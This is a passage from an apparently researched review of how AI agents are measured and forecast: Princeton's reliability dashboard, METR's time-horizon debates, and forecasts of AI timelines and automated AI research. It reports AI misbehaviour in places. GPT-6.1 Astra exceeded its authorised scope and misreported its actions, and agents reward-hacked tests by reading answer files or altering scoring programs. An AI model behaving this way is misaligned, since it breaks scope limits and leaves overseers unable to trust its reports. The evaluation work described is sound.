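With only five runs per task, the new formula has the opposite bias. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but will average 0.20, because some tasks will have four or five matching outcomes by luck. The variable agent would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. Princeton accepts this bias because it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate the results of further runs. But a company deciding whether to use an agent needs that estimate, so it should run each task many more times.

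### What the dashboard adds

In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed 15 agents. The newest used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models from Opus 5 onwards are more reliable.

The new models Princeton added were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

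Across all 15 agents, though, accuracy and reliability go together. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, and the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.88. These are the averages for the two groups:

| | Six most accurate agents | Other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 42% |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.91 |
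| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.75 |

About two-thirds of the gap in overall reliability comes from predictability, the dimension most closely tied to accuracy. An agent with 75% accuracy that claimed 75% confidence on every task would score 0.81 on predictability, the same as the average of the top six. An agent with 42% accuracy that always claimed 42% confidence would score 0.76, well above the other nine's average of 0.62. The better agents are mostly no longer overconfident, but their confidence is still a poor guide to which tasks they have failed.

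The most accurate agent on the dashboard, for example, completes 80% of tasks and has the best safety score, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than guessing. A company that sent the agent's least confident answers to a person would catch only slightly more errors than if it picked answers at random.

### How far to trust the result

The samples are small. Each τ-bench task is 3.8% of the set, so one or two tasks can change an agent's accuracy by several points. Each agent also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different one could change its results. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the kind of harness that many programmers use.

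The harness also caused problems in the first version. Princeton found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that many had visited websites that publish them. A file path also contained the benchmark's name. The team has closed these loopholes and fixed a fault that made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet.

The temperature setting may put newer models at a disadvantage. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so the researchers left them at their default and ran older models at zero. Some of the variation in newer models could come from this difference, although reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

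Self-reported confidence is a limited test of predictability because agents rated their confidence only after they had finished. An agent that recognises a mistake after paying a refund is less useful than one that stops to ask first. The ratings may also depend on how the agent is asked for them, which the company using it could change.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a matter of judgement. They suggest leaving out the metrics for types and order of actions where variety is welcome, as in creative work. If consistency covered only outcomes, the dashboard's top three agents would be less than 0.01 apart, too close to rank from scores rounded to two decimal places.

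The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average. They want companies to treat safety as a separate condition. But a reader who looks only at the overall ranking won't see how safe each agent is.

A weak agent can also get a respectable overall reliability score. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model completed only 20.5% of tasks on τ-bench and broke rules on about 64% of them. Its overall reliability was still 0.70 because it scored 0.98 for robustness and 0.74 for consistency. Its robustness was high because it had little accuracy to lose when conditions changed, and often failing the same tasks again raised its consistency.

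This leaves the overall reliability score less room to rise than accuracy has. Several robustness scores are already at the maximum of 1, so better models can't improve on them. The line for reliability is therefore shallower than the line for accuracy partly because of the scales. The results for consistency and discrimination are stronger evidence of a real gap, because even the best agents score well below the maximum on both.

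### Would higher accuracy be enough?

More accurate agents fail less often, even if their remaining failures are no more predictable. On the dashboard, the nine less accurate agents fail 58% of tasks, and the top six fail 25%. For many users, that difference matters more than a 0.10 change in a reliability score. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, and it could correctly report full confidence on every task.

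Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but say that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers will keep moving to harder tasks as models improve. At any accuracy below 100%, a company still needs to know whether an agent fails only on tasks the company can identify or could fail on any task.

Rabanser and colleagues disagree with the optimists about how much accuracy is enough. They think that when an agent works alone and its mistakes have serious consequences, the pattern of its failures matters until its accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9% and once in 100 days at 99.999%. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect agents based on language models to reach that range on the current path, but they give no measurement that settles the question. Time horizons can't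 settle it either, because estimates at a 99% success rate are too uncertain.

They also concede that extending a straight line through their February results would give 100% reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is plausible, but it is an assumption. If developers start to train for consistency, as they may already have done for calibration, progress could be faster than the past two years suggest.

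Agents need to be more reliable as companies review less of their work. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds without supervision.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and that it also fell short in how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it went beyond its authorised task without asking, or gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

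Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Measuring only the model's success rate would have shown the improvement but not the fault.

OpenAI had reported much better results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The problems with the next version suggest that developers need to repeat such tests for every release, since good behaviour in one model may not carry over to its successor.

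Princeton's metrics would detect only some of the problems OpenAI found. Unauthorised actions would lower a model's safety score, but the overall score leaves safety out, so a model that takes them could still rank first. None of the twelve metrics directly measures whether an agent's account of its work is true. An agent could be right that it had completed a task, and so score well on predictability, while hiding how it did it.

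OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

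## The time horizon is disputed and rebuilt, 2026

METR's time horizon is still the best-known measure of what agents can do. In 2026 critics disputed both its tasks and its figures for how long those tasks take humans. METR also had to revise the measure because few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models.

### Are the tasks like real work?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived, citing METR's own list of differences between them and ordinary work. A program can score every task, which largely excludes work that depends on judging what would be good. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

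Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, accepted much of this in a note for METR in January 2026. He wrote that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand a model every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Horizons also vary enormously between activities, and he puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

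Kwa still claims that the method turns benchmark results into a comparison with people and shows how fast models are improving at software and research tasks. This claim is narrower than the one Witkin attacks.

Automatic scoring may also overstate models' real performance, because developers can train them on any kind of task that a program can grade. Kwa points out that METR could avoid this only by building gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies build.

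Such training could make the trend too steep as well as individual horizons too long. The original study found similar progress on its tidier and messier tasks, but a program graded both, so that comparison can't rule out this problem.

### Who timed the tasks

Witkin also accuses METR of relying on a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR reports that most of the people it hired attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is a narrow group, and Kwa concedes that another group would give different results. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks sooner, so the same models would have shorter horizons.

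A constant bias wouldn't change the growth rate, though, because it would change every model's horizon by the same factor.

An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

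The trend is less certain if the error differs between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger testers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the recent models that solve them would seem less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

METR also has few human completion times for its longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that if researchers have consistently misjudged the length of these tasks, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

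### What 14 tasks can show

Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that determined most of 2025's results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* links to a critique by Shashwat Goel and gives the number as 14 samples, which readers could mistake for the size of the whole test.

The criticism is still serious. Suppose a model passes seven of the 14 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that length, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

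Kwa agrees that the results are imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

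He defends the long-run slope because horizons have grown so much that errors of this size barely change it. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in early 2019, and METR's later estimate for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. That is about 13 doublings in 81 months, or one every 6.1 months. The doubling time would be 6.6 months if Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long, and 5.7 months if it were twice as long.

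The same error matters far more over a single year. Three doublings in 12 months give a doubling time of four months. If the final horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time could be three months or six. The evidence that progress has sped up recently is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the long-run trend.

### A larger suite in January

In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also corrected 53 others, some of which had confusing instructions or scoring errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

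METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the changes:

| Model | Old suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

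Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models were the same, and most of the change came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

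The larger suite made the estimates more precise, but not precise enough to confidently rank models with similar time horizons. The interval is about 2 to 8 hours for GPT-5 and about 3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5.

### A corrected curve in March

On 3 March METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

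METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, because it was the model closest to the limit of the suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| The lowest of several other curves | about 8 hours |
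| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row shows how much a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the curve. A model that never failed an easy task would be better than the real Opus 4.6, but its estimated horizon would be three hours shorter.

The result for private tasks could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public ones during training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Almost all of the difference comes from the public RE-Bench research tasks, where Opus 4.6 improved greatly on Opus 4.5. METR considers those gains genuine because Opus 4.6 is especially good at making programs run faster or score higher, which these tasks require. It takes the gap as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect one model's horizon.

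The human times add more uncertainty. By METR's analysis, about 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true value. The lengths of many of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might shorten those models' time horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

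But METR also leaves out people who failed a task, which biases its horizons downward. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those people's attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. Nobody can say with confidence whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

All these results for Opus 4.6 fall within METR's confidence interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. He notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But the interval is so wide that he couldn't tell whether progress had accelerated.

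### Claude Mythos Preview reaches the limit

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May. It estimated the model's time horizon to be at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and very few that the model reliably failed, so METR couldn't establish the limit of the model's ability.

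In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued that the alarm over this result was unjustified. Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, he wrote, and the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also suggested that much of the recent progress came from better harnesses and tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models.

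Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor measure of reliability. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which group a job belongs to can't rely on the agent to finish it.

But METR's data can't provide good figures for high success rates either. Kwa explains that the 80% horizon isn't fully separate from the 50% horizon, because the same two-parameter curve determines both. If a model gets better at very hard tasks and the curve flattens, its 80% horizon can fall. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has.

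Marcus's point about tools is a weaker objection to the measure, because a time horizon measures a model and its harness together, and a user benefits from a better harness as much as from a better model. His point is still a good reason not to treat the chart as evidence about larger models alone.

### How to score a model that cheats

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the program that measures their speed. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

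The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

The figures can differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, cheating four times and failing twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves out the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

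Counting cheating as failure gives the shortest horizon. It is the natural choice for a client, who gets no useful work from an agent that faked the result. But it may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut.

Leaving out the runs in which an agent cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the others. That is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, because the remaining runs would then be the easier ones. Counting cheating as success gives the longest horizon, and it makes sense only if the aim is to measure how well an agent passes tests. Any skill needed to find a loophole is different from the skill the task was meant to measure.

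The longest of Sol's horizons is at least 24 times the shortest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The two longer figures are also far above METR's 16-hour limit, so they would be unreliable even if everyone agreed on how to treat cheating.

### What the same improvement costs

A pass mark also doesn't show how good a solution is or what it cost. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that includes both. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then make little progress, while people keep finding more, so the agent is better value only on budgets below the horizon.

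METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 recorded steps.

To estimate what this work would have cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR considers the figure very uncertain. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

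Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run to spend on running the model and its experiments. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

At $2,500 for each 1%, people would produce a 1.3% gain for $3,300. An agent with that expenditure horizon is worth using for small improvements, but a team that wants a 4% gain would do better to pay people $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original.

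The comparison may be unfair to the agents. They started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so further gains were probably harder to find. If the $2,500 estimate includes earlier, easier gains, the next 1% would also cost people more than that.

A time horizon would not have shown most of this. With a pass mark of 2%, all six models would have failed, and a gain of 1.5% would have counted the same as no gain. But an expenditure horizon needs a result that a computer can measure, such as training time, so it can't be used for work whose quality people have to judge.

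### METR's November update

METR published its largest revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to its full title, these skills "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite, TH2, has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates. A month of work is about 167 hours, so timing a single attempt would cost about $25,000 at $150 an hour, and METR would need several successful attempts to get a good average. Longer tasks raise the limit of what the suite can measure, but they also make it depend more on estimates, which were already a weak point of TH1.1.

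Time horizons are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week.

The new doubling time is about 110 days. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a doubling time of seven months. In January METR calculated doubling times of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. The new figure falls between them, so a substantially different set of tasks has given a similar rate. The figure for GPT-6 Astra deserves more caution, because it depends on the estimated lengths of long tasks in a way that the growth rate does not.

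### Tasks that need judgement

METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

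According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That verdict depends on the researchers' threshold for usefulness, and it doesn't show how close the best designs came to meeting it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

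Designing an evaluation is part of AI research. A researcher has to decide what is worth measuring, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

OpenAI's figures on its own research also show uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
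| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. He also finds that the gap is growing. He writes that the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

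METR's formula allows a rough comparison. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That implies a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's finding but is weak evidence, because both lengths are far below the shortest tasks in the data.

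The levels differ much more, since 40 hours is about 18 times 2.2 hours. Part of the difference may arise because the two organisations count different people's time. METR's tasks suit a newcomer, while OpenAI's researchers already know their code. In METR's earlier comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, 2.2 hours of their work could take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. Naam's criticism would then be less damaging to METR's measurements, but it would still apply to anyone who reads a 40-hour horizon as a week of an experienced employee's work.

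The direction and approximate rate of METR's trend have held up for tasks that a program can check, because the likely errors are small compared with the growth. The same errors are too large for ranking two models released a few months apart. For work that depends on judgement, METR can report that models trail people, but it has no time horizon showing by how much.

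## How forecasts moved from compute to task duration

Many forecasters now use METR's time horizon to predict when AI will automate its own development. In 2020, the most influential forecast started from computing power instead.

### Dating AI by the computation in a brain

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020, estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

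Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points, or anchors. One of the lowest is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 FLOP. The highest, roughly 10^41, is all the computation that nervous systems performed in the course of evolution. The anchors that got most of the weight imagine a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they calculate its training compute as

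training compute = compute per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Here a data point is one attempt at a task, long enough for the model to learn whether it did well. Training takes about 500,000 times more compute if each attempt has to last a year than if a minute is enough. Cotra called the required length the horizon. It is a property of training, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do.

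Cotra put 90% of her weight on the anchors. *Grokking Bioanchors*, from Epoch AI, explains that she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected how much developers would spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar would buy and how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable when developers can buy as much compute as they need to train it.

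The speed of these trends matters as much as the anchors. In a hypothetical case, the required compute is a billion times what developers can afford. If spending, chips and methods together shrink the gap by a factor of two each year, closing it takes 30 years. At a factor of five each year, it takes 13.

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's results as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Behind these results was Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the required compute every two to three years, which is about a 16-fold reduction in a decade. That assumption now looks badly wrong, because Ho and other researchers later measured a threefold improvement per year, which would be about a 59,000-fold reduction in a decade.

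*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with predicting the current AI boom and finds that most of its assumptions held up better than its critics' did. But it says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had objected that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much a machine of a different design would need. The speed of algorithmic progress partly supports him, because the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by amounts that nobody could have predicted from biology.

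### From a month of work to a date

To forecast with time horizons, a forecaster chooses a task length that seems important, such as a month of human work, and counts how many times the time horizon must double to reach it. This method doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release, in the second half of 2029. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be seven months later, whereas halving the doubling time would make it 2.4 years earlier. Errors in the growth rate therefore affect the forecast much more than errors in any one model's horizon.

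The researchers expected limits on compute to slow growth somewhat, and expected AI to speed it up by doing research once horizons reached tens of hours. According to METR's November results, the best public models have reached that range.

Kwa and colleagues also point out that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, because it could complete any task that people can, however long. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives on a particular date, the doublings must start to come faster before then.

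### When each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds this possibility into its models. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. Its models extend the time horizon trend to the point where AI can automate coding. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

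Some proposed thresholds for full automation of coding are as high as 125 years of human work. From Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, that is about 14 doublings. If the first takes four months, small changes in the parameter have large effects:

| Each doubling takes | Time for 14 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.6 years | Late 2028 |
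| The same time | 4.7 years | Late 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | 9.3 years | Mid-2035 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months. Thomas Kwa has noted that changing this parameter in the project's own model can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a reason to expect doublings of task duration to get easier. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long project divides fairly well, and a years-long project nearly always consists of smaller ones. If that holds for AI, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself.

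She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would take. If he is right that team time better reflects difficulty, horizons based on one person's time should have started to grow faster than exponentially in 2026. METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months is within the range it had measured for 2023 to 2025, so that acceleration is not yet visible.

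Cotra's predictions show how hard it is to forecast even one year ahead. In mid-January 2026, her median forecast for the best horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year was about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she raised her median to over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is well above her first forecast and well below her second, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

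### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The project's forecasts still depend on compute. According to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original model used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, then projected when developers would have that much. This is Cotra's method, except that the compute requirement comes from tests of AI models instead of from the brain.

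AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later forecasts use two further milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work.

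| Forecast published | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025, model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| November 2026, all forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026, all forecasters | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

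The model's dates for December come from a Japanese commentary, 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which describes them as representative values, not predictions of a particular month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. A major reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

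In August the project added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up people's work, and its forecast dates moved only slightly. They moved much more on 10 November, in an update whose title said the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, whose median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters assume that nobody will deliberately slow development much.

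The biggest cause of this change was METR's report on Anthropic, not a new time horizon. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

That relies heavily on an uncertain estimate whose main evidence is redacted. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

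### What slower growth in compute would do

Time horizons and compute have grown together since 2019, so a forecaster who extends the horizon trend also assumes that compute will keep growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens to time horizons if compute growth slows.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms. Compute also affects algorithms, because developers need it to test new ideas. If compute grows more slowly, models get less training and researchers also find improvements more slowly. Both time horizons and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From these pieces, Whitfill and colleagues derive that

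growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time horizons take to double. If compute doubles every 5.2 months and horizons every seven, slowing compute growth to one doubling a year would lengthen the horizon doubling time to about 16 months. Eight doublings of the horizon would then take almost 11 years instead of less than five.

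Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows over time. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The researchers also report experiments that are consistent with the theory, but they call this evidence limited.

The weak point of their model is its assumption that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms ever faster without more compute. METR's report counts against this assumption because it attributes the acceleration at Anthropic mostly to AI, not to faster growth in compute. The Indian Express also quotes METR as saying it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research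 breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

A year of faster progress doesn't prove that research can continue without more compute, because Anthropic's compute was also growing that year, though no faster than before. An AI that writes code ten times faster still needs chips to run the experiments. The seven-year delay is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI can't make up for a shortage of compute, and current evidence makes that less likely than it seemed in 2025.

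### Does progress have a scale?

Forecasters often ask whether AI is accelerating. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they can't tell from any existing measure, because none has a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability.

A temperature rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as one from 30°C to 40°C, but scores on a maths test don't work this way. If Alice gets six questions right and Bob gets four, Alice is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better. Lewis thinks AI tests can usually put models in order but can't show how far apart they are. Without those distances, we can't measure how fast AI is improving or whether its progress is accelerating.

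He tests this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's development of the common scale that Ho and colleagues built. The index combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have taken only a minority of the tests. It assumes that

score = S(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. S is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

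The choice of curve determines how much ability a given rise in score represents. On the standard curve, for a benchmark where a equals 1, a rise from 27% to 50% represents one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% represents two. With a straight line, the second rise would represent only about 1.7 times as much ability as the first. Epoch AI's researchers tried both shapes, and they fit the data almost equally well.

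Lewis considers this a minor problem because it changes the overall picture little. He is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. The index began to rise faster in mid-2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. At the time, researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning, the skills those models are best at. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the index doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will look like acceleration.

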